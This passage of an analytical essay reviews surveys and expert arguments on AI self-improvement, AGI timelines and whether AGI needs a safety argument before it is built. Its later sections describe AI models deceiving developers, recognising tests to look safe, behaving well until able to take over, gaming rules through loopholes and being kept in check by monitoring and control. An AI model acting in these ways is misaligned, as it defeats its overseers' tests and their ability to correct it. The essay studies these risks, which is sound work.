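The study can't be used to estimate how common any of these views is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", and recruited ten through recommendations and professional contacts. The evidence for a divide between companies and universities comes from only a handful of people on each side. The interviews are better evidence that people who know the subject well still disagree, so the disagreement isn't only due to academics not having heard the arguments.

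The interviewees were also divided over "red lines", thresholds that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One complained that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about. Others feared that a red line would block harmless progress if drawn too early and be useless if drawn too late. Almost all the interviewees preferred measures that make progress visible, such as mandatory reporting. So a researcher can rank automated AI research among the worst risks and still object to a fixed point at which it must stop.

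Outsiders may not find out right away when AI reaches this point. Half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use. If companies do this with AGI, it could exist for some time before it meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which requires a system that people can buy.

### How quickly could AI improve itself?

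In September 2026, 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* The company researchers signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Yann LeCun, whom the press often calls a "godfather" of AI alongside Hinton and Bengio, did not take part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

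Their argument starts with the number of researchers. Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI, but a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers allow. A Chinese news report, 董's *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, gives the paper's estimate that a leading company's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least several million top human researchers. These AI researchers would help build better AI, making the workforce even more effective.

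This loop speeds up if the returns to research effort, *r*, are above 1, and slows down if they are below 1. Roughly, *r* is the number of times AI's research ability doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is 1.5, doubling the effort multiplies ability by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, and each round of improvement comes faster than the last. If *r* is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies ability by only about 1.4, and each round takes longer than the last.

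The paper takes central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from historical data on three areas of AI research. If AI research becomes fully automated and returns stay in this range, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's rate would then take

52 ÷ 10 ≈ 5 weeks

Headlines about a year's progress in five weeks usually leave out both conditions and the year and a half it would take to reach that speed.

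The second condition looks especially uncertain. The historical data come from a period when researchers also had access to increasing computing power. If the supply of chips for experiments is the main limit, a million extra researchers may mostly have to wait for the same chips. Eleven of the 25 people whom Field and colleagues interviewed raised computing power as a possible limit. According to InfoCom, the September paper accepts that hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could all prevent an explosion.

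Diminishing returns to research might not be enough to prevent explosive growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* presents an economic model in which automation could offset them in two ways. Advances in one area of research can make research in other areas more productive, and higher output can pay for more research.

Forecasters are more doubtful than the September paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. The estimate, apparently the superforecasters', rose to only 18% if AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. One reason for doubt is that it often takes a long time to find out whether a change to an algorithm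 has improved a model.

After that study, in August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The figure is self-reported, and the remaining 74% may well include the hardest work. But if it's even roughly right, the automation of AI research has already begun, though it's unclear how far it will go.

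The September paper proposes that governments place auditors in frontier companies and have the power to limit the pace of progress and stop high-stakes experiments. This comes fairly close to requiring a safety argument before anyone builds dangerous AGI. But governments would still have to decide when to stop an experiment, and developers may not have to prove anything first.

### From test scores to real work

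METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a software task can take a human and still be completed by the system at a given success rate. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030. The panel's median date for AGI was 2050. The experts evidently think AI will take much longer to outperform most professionals in every office job than to do a day's programming reliably.

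In January 2026, HotNews.ro reported the views of Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*. He thought many people had moved their AGI dates later over the past year because they had noticed how uneven AI's performance is. He also cited the "enormous inertia" of the real world as a reason for caution, since it delays change even when the technology works.

Both are good reasons to expect AI to take a long time to transform hospitals or courts. They may matter less for AI research, where a program can run code and check the result at once. A forecaster who thinks test scores poorly predict how well AI will do most jobs could still expect AI to automate AI research soon, and the improved AI to then handle the other jobs. This is probably why people who disagree about an intelligence explosion give such different dates for AGI.

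### How earlier forecasts have held up

Nobody can yet check the ESPAI's dates for HLMI, but all three revisions since 2016 have moved them earlier. If the forecasts were good, new evidence would push the dates later about as often as earlier. Three revisions are too few to prove much, but they suggest that conference authors have been slow to react to progress.

The panel's short-term forecasts have also been too cautious. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

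The 80% horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, would need about 1.4 doublings to grow from about three hours to eight. Field and colleagues report that one frontier researcher assumed a doubling every four months for their own planning. That figure was for tasks AI completes half the time, but if the 80% horizon grew as quickly, it would reach eight hours in under six months. The experts expected this to take until 2030, and the superforecasters until 2028.

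Pachocki of OpenAI has a better forecasting record so far. Lermen reports that Pachocki predicted an autonomous AI research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. That roughly matches the intern prediction, although only OpenAI can confirm this report. The 2028 prediction is much more ambitious.

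The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI fully automates coding and AI research by 2027. But lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date had already slipped to 2028 before the scenario came out, and other members of the team expected it later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. By August 2026, the dates had moved slightly earlier, according to the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

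In November the group's forecasts moved much closer to its original scenario. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

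These forecasters change their minds often, but they explain their reasoning in more detail than most, and changing a forecast in response to evidence is better than ignoring the evidence. Still, a single report moved Lifland's date by three years, so the new date could easily move again. thezvi, who broadly agrees with the group, thinks the chance of such an AI in 2027 is somewhat under 50%.

The group also assumes in its new forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. If frontier developers did wait for a good safety argument before building dangerous AGI, it could arrive much later than forecast. The forecasters want an industry-wide pause, so they hope AGI arrives later than they predict.

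## How much safety work do researchers want, and how soon?

If a researcher thinks dangerous AGI needs a safety argument before it is built, the argument has to be ready by the date she expects AGI. The more work it takes, the earlier that work has to start. The ESPAI question closest to this is whether society should prioritise AI safety research more or less than it does now. In the 2024 round, 72% of respondents wanted it prioritised more or much more, according to Portfolio.

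### Support grew before the dates moved

In 2016, just under half of the researchers surveyed wanted more safety work. Accounts differ on the exact share, but not by enough to matter. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives 48% in its text, but its detailed results show 35% for "more" and 12% for "much more", which makes 47%. Rounding can explain this, since 35.4% and 12.4% would add up to 47.8%. But it can't explain the 49% that *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gives for the same survey, because two numbers that round to 35 and 12 total less than 48. AI Impacts has since changed its code and data cleaning, which shifted one of its forecast dates by a year and may also explain the 49%.

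By 2022, 69% wanted more safety work. In the autumn of 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 524 authors from the same two conferences and found 68% in favour, so most of the increase had probably happened by then. They warned that they had defined safety differently from the 2016 survey, which might account for some of the rise. AI Impacts kept its 2022 survey as close to the 2016 one as it could and still found an increase of about 20 percentage points, which largely resolves this concern.

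The 2023 figure comes from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Survey | Wanted more safety research | 50% date for HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 47–49% | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 68% | |
| ESPAI 2022 | 69% | 2059 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 70% | 2047 |
| ESPAI 2024 | 72% | 2042 |

Between 2016 and 2022, support for safety research jumped while the expected date of HLMI hardly changed. Over the next two years, the date came 17 years closer, but support rose by only three points, which could easily be chance. If researchers wanted safety work mainly because they thought AGI was near, we would expect support to rise most when the expected date came closer.

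A weakness of this comparison is that respondents judge their ideal against whatever society is doing at the time. If safety research grew a lot after 2022, their idea of the right amount could also have risen considerably while the share of respondents wanting more stayed at 70%.

### What counts as safety research?

AI Impacts defines safety research very broadly, telling respondents that it is any AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than improving what they can do. Its examples include research on long-term existential risks, but also work on making models easier for people to interpret, formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) and policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits. Someone who thinks AGI is unrealistic but wants better rules for AI in hospitals could therefore honestly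 answer "much more".

In 2023, AI Impacts gave some respondents a version of the question with one more example of safety research, methods for finding and reducing bias in AI models. Their answers didn't differ significantly from everyone else's. Perhaps most respondents already thought safety research included such work, or perhaps they paid little attention to the examples.

Zhang and colleagues defined safety as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following "the operator's intentions". This covers a lot of ordinary product development, such as training a chatbot to follow instructions. AI Impacts would exclude that training if its main purpose was to make the chatbot more capable.

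The same respondents seem to have had fairly practical dangers in mind. Zhang and colleagues asked them how important it was for companies and governments to manage various issues carefully over the next ten years. The respondents' top five were bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving cars, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. They thought value alignment (making AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values) was less important than the US public did.

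Another result from the 2023 ESPAI points the same way. About 55% of respondents thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. If the random groups who answered the two questions were alike, at least a quarter of researchers must have held this view and also wanted more safety research:

70% + 55% − 100% = 25%

Researchers may well want more work on bias or reliability while thinking that fears about AGI are mostly confused, so the 72% in the latest round is a poor estimate of how many want more work on making AGI safe.

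### More than what?

A respondent who thinks safety should go from 1% of AI research to 2% can answer "more", and so can one who thinks it should go from 5% to 30%. In a field of 10,000 full-time researchers, the first wants 100 extra people to work on safety and the second wants 2,500.

Respondents also have to guess how much safety research there is already. A researcher who believes it makes up 20% of the field and would prefer 15% will answer "less". But if the true share is 3%, she wants five times as much as there is.

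The share of researchers who work on safety is hard to measure, and it also depends on how safety is defined. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, 15% of respondents rated themselves "very familiar" with AI safety, meaning they had worked on it. But the question covered safety in the broad sense, so someone who had written one paper on robustness several years earlier could have chosen the same answer. AI Impacts put a rough upper limit of 10.3% on the share of its 2023 respondents who work on safety. Seth Baum found in 2017 that 12 of 45 AGI projects were working on safety, but each of the 12 could have had anything from one part-time researcher to a whole department doing that work.

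All of these are counts of who does any safety work, and the amount of work could be much smaller. If 15% of researchers work on safety and spend a fifth of their time on it, the field's total effort is

15% × 20% = 3%

The fifth is a guess, but it shows how safety work could look fairly common in a field that does very little of it. Doubling the effort would then bring it to 6%. Some who answered "more" would be pleased with that, and others would think it far too little.

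AI Impacts also doesn't ask respondents what should get less money or attention in return. Support might well be lower if the money came out of their own grants.

### What would researchers give up?

Zhang and colleagues asked researchers about "pre-publication review", which would affect their own work. Institutions would have a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing research before it comes out. 59% agreed that machine-learning institutions should do this, though only 20% agreed strongly. People who knew more about AI safety, or gave it a higher priority, were more likely to agree.

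This is better evidence than the 68% that researchers would accept some inconvenience, because reviews take up their time and may delay their papers. But it demands much less than a safety argument would. An institution only has to hold the discussion, and can then publish the research regardless of what its staff conclude. They have finished the research by that point, so the review can't stop them from building anything. Organisers of the NeurIPS conference went a little further in 2020, when they rejected four papers on ethical grounds after consulting ethics advisers.

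The respondents were more definite about lethal autonomous weapons, with 58% strongly opposed to other researchers working on them and 31% of all respondents saying they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to do such work. People don't always do what they tell a survey they would do, but around 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon project in 2018, and Google then chose not to renew the contract. Asking researchers what they would do if their employer was about to build AGI without a safety argument would test the conditional much better than asking whether they want more safety research.

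On the speed of AI progress, researchers are split almost evenly. AI Impacts asks what global rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Portfolio gives the 2024 results, and Grace and colleagues those for 2023:

| Preferred pace | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 38% | 34% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Slower | 35% | 34% |
| Of which "much slower" | 5% | 9% |

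The share of researchers who wanted much slower progress nearly doubled, but the total share who wanted any slowdown stayed about the same.

So researchers broadly support safety research, but only a minority want AI progress to slow down. Since 72% wanted more safety research and 34% wanted slower progress in 2024, at least 38% wanted more safety research without slower progress, again assuming the groups who answered the two questions were alike. These people presumably think safety research can keep up with the rest of AI if it gets more resources.

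AI Impacts tells respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so fear of losing a race can't explain why so few want to slow down. Many respondents probably want the benefits of AI sooner. Others may not have been thinking about AGI, since the question covers only five years and the respondents' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 18 years.

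In 2023, about a third of the conference authors who answered a survey wanted slower progress, so unease about the pace of AI already extended well beyond a small group of safety campaigners. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, takes a more recent poll, apparently the one by Cybernews, as a sign that this unease is no longer confined to such a group.

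### Important, but not yet

AI Impacts also asks about a specific safety problem that is much closer to the usual fears about AGI. It shows respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with a highly capable AI system, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". If the system's goal leaves out something people care about, the system may push that thing to an extreme when doing so helps it reach the goal even slightly.

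In 2016, 70% of respondents thought this was at least a moderately important problem. Only 8.4% thought working on it at the time was more valuable than working on other problems in the field, and 63% thought it was less valuable.

These answers don't have to conflict. The 70% includes 31% of respondents who called the problem only "moderately" important, and they could easily have thought that most other problems mattered more. But the other 39% called it important or among the most important problems in the field. Even if everyone who thought it more valuable to work on than other problems was in this group, about 31% of respondents considered the problem important and still saw no special value in working on it then.

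AI Impacts summarised the 2016 results as "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments, noting that a third of researchers thought Russell's problem was at least as valuable to work on as other problems. That summary is generous, because most of that third thought it was equally valuable rather than more valuable. The results show fairly broad support for the premise that there is a problem, but much less for the conclusion that the field should start working on it.

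By 2023, respondents took the problem more seriously, and 54% said it was very important or among the most important in the field. The share who rated it harder or much harder than other problems in AI rose from 33% in 2016 to 57%. But respondents still didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than those other problems.

This is puzzling, because an important and unusually hard problem should look more attractive to work on when people expect it to matter 14 years sooner than they used to. A reader of thezvi's blog suggested that researchers may consider alignment intractable, for now or for good. It would then make sense for them to leave it alone, since researchers build careers on problems they can solve. But anyone who thinks that alignment is intractable, that AGI is dangerous, and that dangerous AGI needs a safety argument before it is built has to accept a very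 long delay, unless someone finds a way to show that AGI is safe without solving alignment.

Another explanation is that researchers think there's plenty of time.

### When would the work have to start?

The latest year in which work on a safety argument can begin is the year AGI arrives minus the number of years the work takes. Someone who expects AGI in 2042 and thinks the argument will take five years to make can wait until

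2042 − 5 = 2037

Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and thinks the argument will take ten years should have started in

2030 − 10 = 2020

Both researchers accept the same conditional, but they would have to do very different things to meet it. The first can spend the next decade on other work and never have to delay AGI. On the second's timeline, the safety work is already six years late in 2026. If it starts now, it will finish in 2036, six years after AGI becomes possible, so she has to ask the whole field to wait until then to build it.

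How long a researcher thinks the safety argument will take can matter more than when they expect AGI. A researcher who expects AGI in 2042 but thinks the argument will take 20 years should have started in 2022, while one who expects AGI in 2030 and thinks two years will be enough can wait until 2028. The first researcher has more reason to hurry despite expecting AGI later. Even if researchers disagree only about dates and effort, as some observers say, that disagreement is large enough for one to favour a halt and another to favour carrying on as usual.

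When safety work needs to start also depends on how much risk of finishing late a researcher will accept. The combined forecast in the 2023 ESPAI gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Suppose a researcher shares this forecast, treats HLMI as the point at which AGI becomes dangerous, and thinks the safety argument will take five years. If she starts in 2042, there is a 50% chance that HLMI will arrive before she finishes. To have a 90% chance of finishing first, she would have had to start 20 years earlier, in 2022, the year before the survey.

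Planning around the middle of the forecast may be part of the reason so few researchers think alignment is especially valuable to work on now. In 2016 the middle was 2061, so someone who planned that way and thought the work would take ten years could wait until 2051 to start. Engineers who write safety cases plan for the early end of a forecast, because being late even one time in ten would be far too often.

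The demand for "more" safety research could matter because extra people can make up for some lost time. If a safety argument needs 1,000 person-years of work, 100 people would take ten years and 500 would take two, provided they could divide the work perfectly. In practice they can't, because some results depend on earlier ones. Some of the work may also be impossible until there are systems that closely resemble AGI. A researcher who thinks most of the work must wait for such systems will see little point in starting early, however soon she expects AGI.

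## Must safety be argued for in advance, or can problems be fixed as they appear?

Researchers who see little point in starting safety work early often assume that AI's problems will show up in time for developers to fix them. Others think the safety argument has to come first, because the failure that showed it was needed might kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, doubts that anyone can make such an argument with present methods and wants development to stop. Yann LeCun and some other critics think the demand for a safety argument in advance is based on a mistaken picture of AI.

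### Fixing problems as they appear

Rohin Shah defended gradual correction in an interview with AI Impacts in August 2019, when he was a PhD student. He guessed there was a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if the AI safety field vanished. He assumed that the field's existing results would survive and that conscientious researchers would remain elsewhere in AI.

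Shah's 90% estimate covers only AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with ours. It excludes people using AI to kill. It also excludes a slow handover of the economy to AI until humans have little say, which he thought entirely possible. He later added that he might have answered 80% or 95% at another time of day, though probably not 70% or 99%.

His main reason was that AI improves gradually. He imagined a system twice as capable as a human, then three times, then four. The earlier systems would fail in ways that don't kill everyone, and developers would learn from the failures. He expected any extinction to involve deception, because people would switch off an AI they knew was working against them. But some weaker system should have tried to deceive people earlier, and he would be very surprised if nobody had noticed.

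Shah also thought developers had good reason to be careful, because a company would gain nothing from an AI that killed everyone, including its own staff, whereas a country can gain from threatening a rival with nuclear weapons. He expected the fear of extinction to restrain the US and China somewhat, even if both believed that the first to build AGI would win everything.

Shah cited fairness as evidence that the field responds to problems. Once people noticed that AI systems could be unfair, researchers did a great deal of work on the problem. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought this was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. Fairness is a weak precedent for AGI, since a company can correct an unfair system after it has done some damage. Many researchers also cared about fairness for reasons unrelated to their work, so they may be slower to take up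 a problem that their colleagues find strange.

Shah now leads work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, and his view has not changed much. In a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that catastrophic misalignment was plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but that no argument had persuaded him to expect it by default. For example, developers might accidentally reward an AI for deceiving them. According to the full transcript, *rohin shah on agi safety*, he thinks training tasks will last a week or a month at most, so the AI would most likely learn to cheat for a high score within that time. It would need much longer-term goals to have a reason to take over the world.

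He takes little comfort from the good behaviour of today's models. His original worry was about AI whose reasoning people can't follow, and he doesn't think existing systems have reached that point.

Shah's team made the case for gradual correction more formally in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general abilities won't make large, sudden jumps relative to the computing power, data and research effort that go into it. If so, developers can test their safety methods on each system and find the mistakes before the next one. The methods don't have to work on arbitrarily capable AI, although safety margins must be wider when progress is harder to predict.

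Shah doesn't reject the claim that dangerous AGI needs a safety argument before it is built. He wants one for the systems that are coming soon, but doesn't think anyone needs to know how to align superintelligence before building those systems. He told Wiblin that Google DeepMind would probably argue that its Gemini models are safe from misalignment, at least in internal use, by relying on "control", which means monitoring and restrictions designed to work even if a model is misaligned. His team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, and he said that if it was unprepared, the response might include slowing down or pausing.

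### Fixes that hide the fault

One objection to fixing problems as they appear is that developers will fix only the symptoms and carry on. Shah knew in 2019 that several people disagreed with him about whether this would happen, but he couldn't say why their intuitions differed from his.

Suppose a developer finds that a model lies in 50 out of 1,000 tests, and trains it until it lies in none of them. If the tests resemble real use, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that the true rate of lying is below

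3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%

But the model may instead have learned to recognise the tests. The developer would then see the same zero, and the 0.3% figure would be meaningless. This is a practical worry because models are getting better at telling tests from real use.

Shah's own description of building Gemini also makes patches seem likely. He told Wiblin that a single model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, such as following instructions, running quickly and speaking many languages. A change that makes it safer can unexpectedly interfere with the others. When a problem turns up after release, his colleagues therefore mostly leave the model alone and adjust the filters around it, which he accepts won't solve everything. Filters can prevent real harm, and a developer could base a decent safety argument on good ones, but the model behind them still has the fault.

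A more serious problem is that an AI might behave well until it is powerful enough to take over. In *rohin shah on agi safety*, Shah accepts that AI will at some point become strong enough to do this, and that safety methods will have to keep working after that point, even if the AI knows whether it has passed it. He argues that researchers can study the underlying difficulties beforehand, such as how to supervise a system that knows more than they do. That is a good reason to expect useful research, but a weaker safety argument, because somebody still has to explain why methods tested only on systems that couldn't take over will work on one that can.

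### How much depends on gradual progress

Shah told AI Impacts that if AI went from below human level to far beyond it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at about 70%, perhaps more. His overall estimate was about 10%, so he can't have thought such a jump was more likely than

10% ÷ 70% ≈ 14%

Someone who thinks a jump is as likely as not should put the chance of doom at 35% or more, even if they agree with Shah about everything else. Shah didn't trust these numbers much, and we shouldn't either, but they show that most of his optimism depended on expecting gradual progress.

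The evidence has mostly supported Shah's view that AI abilities improve gradually. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that scaling up AI systems has tended not to produce sudden leaps on broad tests. Shah also worked with the research group Epoch AI to combine many tests into one measure of ability, and found steady progress since 2020.

However, progress can be smooth relative to the resources that go into it and still be too fast for the people in charge. Suppose developers need six months to find a fault, understand it and fix it. If AI's abilities double every year, it becomes about 1.4 times as capable while they work. If they double every month, it becomes

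2^6 = 64 times as capable

By then, the system the developers have fixed hardly resembles the current one. Shah answers that AI able to speed up other AI research will also speed up safety research, if companies devote enough computing power to it. He also expects an intelligence explosion to take years rather than months. He is less hopeful about governance, because AI may be worse at that kind of work and the people who do it may not want AI's help.

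He also conceded to Wiblin that, although he expects abilities to improve smoothly, a model's tendency to misbehave could change a lot from one version to the next, because small differences in the final stages of training can have large effects. A good record for one model is therefore only modest evidence about its successor. If a safety case depends on a model's good intentions, the developer has to test them again before every release.

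### Requiring the argument first

Yoshua Bengio doesn't think we can count on having time to correct mistakes. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he starts from the fact that nobody knows how to make AGI behave as its developers intend. He doesn't claim that catastrophe is certain, but he thinks the possible loss is so large that people should have "very strong evidence" before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. He wants to be sure that the probability of extinction is infinitesimal. If every country and company could cooperate perfectly, he would want nobody to run an experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating uncontrolled AGI.

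He is also unconvinced by the argument that companies will only want safe AI. Fossil fuel companies and the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, found it profitable to put other people at risk. Shah could reply that an AI company's executives would die along with everyone else. But executives who want to live might still take the risk because, as Bengio points out, the dangers are so uncertain that developers can easily convince themselves they will find a solution in time.

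His best argument against fixing problems one at a time is that a more capable AI will find more loopholes in its rules. Suppose a company gives an AI the goal of raising profits and a safety rule to obey the law and not mislead customers. If there is no easy way to do both, the AI has to search for actions that satisfy the wording of the rule and still raise profits, much as a team of lawyers does. A more capable AI is better at this search. Governments patch their laws when companies exploit them, but we may not get many chances to patch the rules for a superintelligence.

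Stuart Russell asks for something closer to proof, and has long argued for "provably beneficial" AI, designed with a mathematical guarantee under stated assumptions. He has also proposed red lines, such as an AI copying itself or breaking into other computers without permission, and would require developers to show with high confidence that their systems won't cross them. The red lines are easier to check than Bengio's standard because they concern particular kinds of behaviour, but a system could cross none of them and still do harm in a way nobody had listed.

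Shah told AI Impacts that proving an AI system aligned or beneficial was "basically impossible". One reason to agree is that a proof requires a precise definition of harm, and Bengio's argument about loopholes suggests that nobody can write such a definition. If so, demanding proof amounts to demanding that AGI never be built, and people who would accept a good argument short of proof should say so.

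Waiting also has costs. About 60 million people die every year. If AGI could prevent half of those deaths, a ten-year delay would cost 300 million lives, while extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

300 million ÷ 8 billion = 3.75 percentage points

The figure of one half is a guess, and including future generations would greatly strengthen the case for waiting. Still, a researcher who puts the risk at 1% could reject a ten-year delay based on these numbers without being reckless about human life, even though engineers in high-hazard industries would never accept a 1% risk. Bengio would rather find a cure for cancer a bit later and invest in controlling the risks first. Whether that is the better choice depends on how much the delay reduces the risk, which neither side knows.

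### Stopping because nobody can make the argument

MIRI is more pessimistic than Bengio about what current research can achieve. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods and understanding, "it would go catastrophically wrong". His colleague Nate Soares gave a reason on Spencer Greenberg's podcast, Clearer Thinking. He said that if an AI doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, people tend to die as a side effect, even if the AI doesn't hate anyone.

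MIRI blames the way developers make AI. They train a system until it performs well instead of writing its goals, and they can't simply look inside to see what goals it has learned. Shah gave AI Impacts an example of how this happens, in which a search through computer programs looks for one that plays noughts and crosses well. At first the search finds rules of thumb, such as taking the centre square. Eventually it finds a program that works through every possible game and picks the winning moves, so a simple search has produced a program that plans. Evolution similarly selected for reproduction and produced humans, who often plan not to reproduce.

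If a trained AI ends up with goals of its own like this, good behaviour in training doesn't show what those goals are. Developers also can't safely run the decisive test, which is to give the AI enough power to take over and see what it does. MIRI therefore wants governments to agree to halt the race to superintelligence.

Shah and MIRI agree that nobody is about to prove advanced AI safe. MIRI thinks only a proof would be enough, whereas Shah thinks ordinary testing and correction probably will be. He doubts that a trained AI will pursue a single goal with perfect consistency, since humans are intelligent yet seek power only half-heartedly and often change what they want. When an interviewer objected that a human with enormous power could still be dangerous, Shah agreed. By 2025 he accepted that the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made misaligned goals plausible, but he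 still couldn't see how Yudkowsky got from plausible to "extremely likely".

If AGI is dangerous and nobody can make a good argument that it is safe, nobody should build it, whether the chance of disaster is 20% or 95%. MIRI can therefore justify a halt without proving that disaster is almost certain, but it does need to show that current methods can't produce a good safety argument. Its case is much stronger for superintelligence than for AGI that is about as capable as the people and AI systems watching it, because good monitoring and restrictions might be enough to contain the less capable system.

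Scher also told TVW that the median AI researcher sees about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The ESPAI's question covered permanent loss of human power as well as extinction, and it was not conditional on continuing to build. A median of 10% is a reason to ask for a safety argument, but it offers little support for MIRI's view that disaster is the expected result.

### Rejecting the picture of AI behind the demand

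LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. According to TVW, he sees "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger, because people will get nearly all their information through AI. If he is right, strict safety requirements could increase that danger by limiting AI to the few companies that can afford to meet them.

He has compared AI safety to the safety of jet engines. Engineers made jets reliable by building and refining them, and nobody could have written a useful safety argument for a modern airliner before jet engines existed. Likewise, he argues, nobody yet has a design for human-level AI, so it is too early to argue about whether it would be safe. He favours open models that anyone can inspect and adapt, and AI that can act only in ways that satisfy objectives its designers built in, including guardrails against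 harm.

The jet comparison works only if the early failures are survivable, and the other side disputes that they would be. The guardrails are a version of Bengio's rule S, so LeCun would have to explain why a very capable system wouldn't find the loopholes in them. Bengio points out that nobody can repair an open model after its release, and that a defender with a good AI may not be able to stop an attacker who uses another AI to make a bioweapon. But he shares the fear of concentrated power, and would address it by putting independent scientists and representatives of the public on the companies' boards.

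The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and expect its effects to spread over decades, as those of electricity did. They think safety depends mostly on how people use a model, so nobody can establish it by studying the model alone. For example, a request for a persuasive email may look the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into defences where harm would occur, such as email filters and computer security, and into making society more resilient.

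Viewing AI as a normal technology is closer to the engineers' tradition than it first appears, because a safety case is made for a stated use. Someone with this view could require a safety case from a hospital that wants AI to prescribe drugs, but would object to requiring one for AGI in general, before anyone knows what it will be used for.

Developers are the first to use their own models. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new system, but the developer can use it for AI research the same day. Slow adoption by others does not protect against failures during training or testing.

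### Who has to prove what?

Much of this disagreement is about which side must make its case first. In 2022, Greenberg asked on Twitter what people thought of the charge that groups building AGI were reckless because they knew the risks and carried on. Michael Page replied that these groups mostly weren't aware of the risks, since nobody had laid out the case very clearly. He added that people who say we will all die if someone builds a technology rightly have a high burden of proof.

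Rob Bensinger, who had worked at MIRI, disagreed. He thought there were more than enough good introductions to the subject, and that people who build a machine should need less proof before taking a grave risk seriously, because they have a duty to check their own work. In a footnote he narrowed this to a lower "burden of inquiry", meaning that builders should investigate a grave danger sooner but shouldn't believe in it on weaker evidence.

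Bensinger cites an example from Yudkowsky that shows why this distinction is useful. Someone cautiously estimating a toll bridge's income should assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer designing it should assume ten times the expected traffic, much of it heavy trucks. Neither believes their own figure. Similarly, a researcher can think an AGI catastrophe unlikely and still insist that developers plan for one.

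Page has a point, because anyone can imagine a new technology causing a disaster. If that were enough to put the burden of proof on developers, nobody could build anything, because no one can prove that a disaster is impossible. But it would be unreasonable to make critics prove that AGI will be catastrophic. The most convincing proof would come only from the catastrophe, critics can't examine a system that doesn't exist yet, and the companies control most of the evidence about existing systems.

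A sensible compromise is that critics must show that the danger is plausible, and builders must then show that it is acceptably small. Critics have probably shown that it is plausible. Shah rejects most of MIRI's reasoning and still finds catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to spend his career on. LeCun would disagree, but he is now arguing against optimists as well as pessimists. Page's high burden of proof is fair for people who say that everyone will die, but one can ask for a safety argument without proving that claim.

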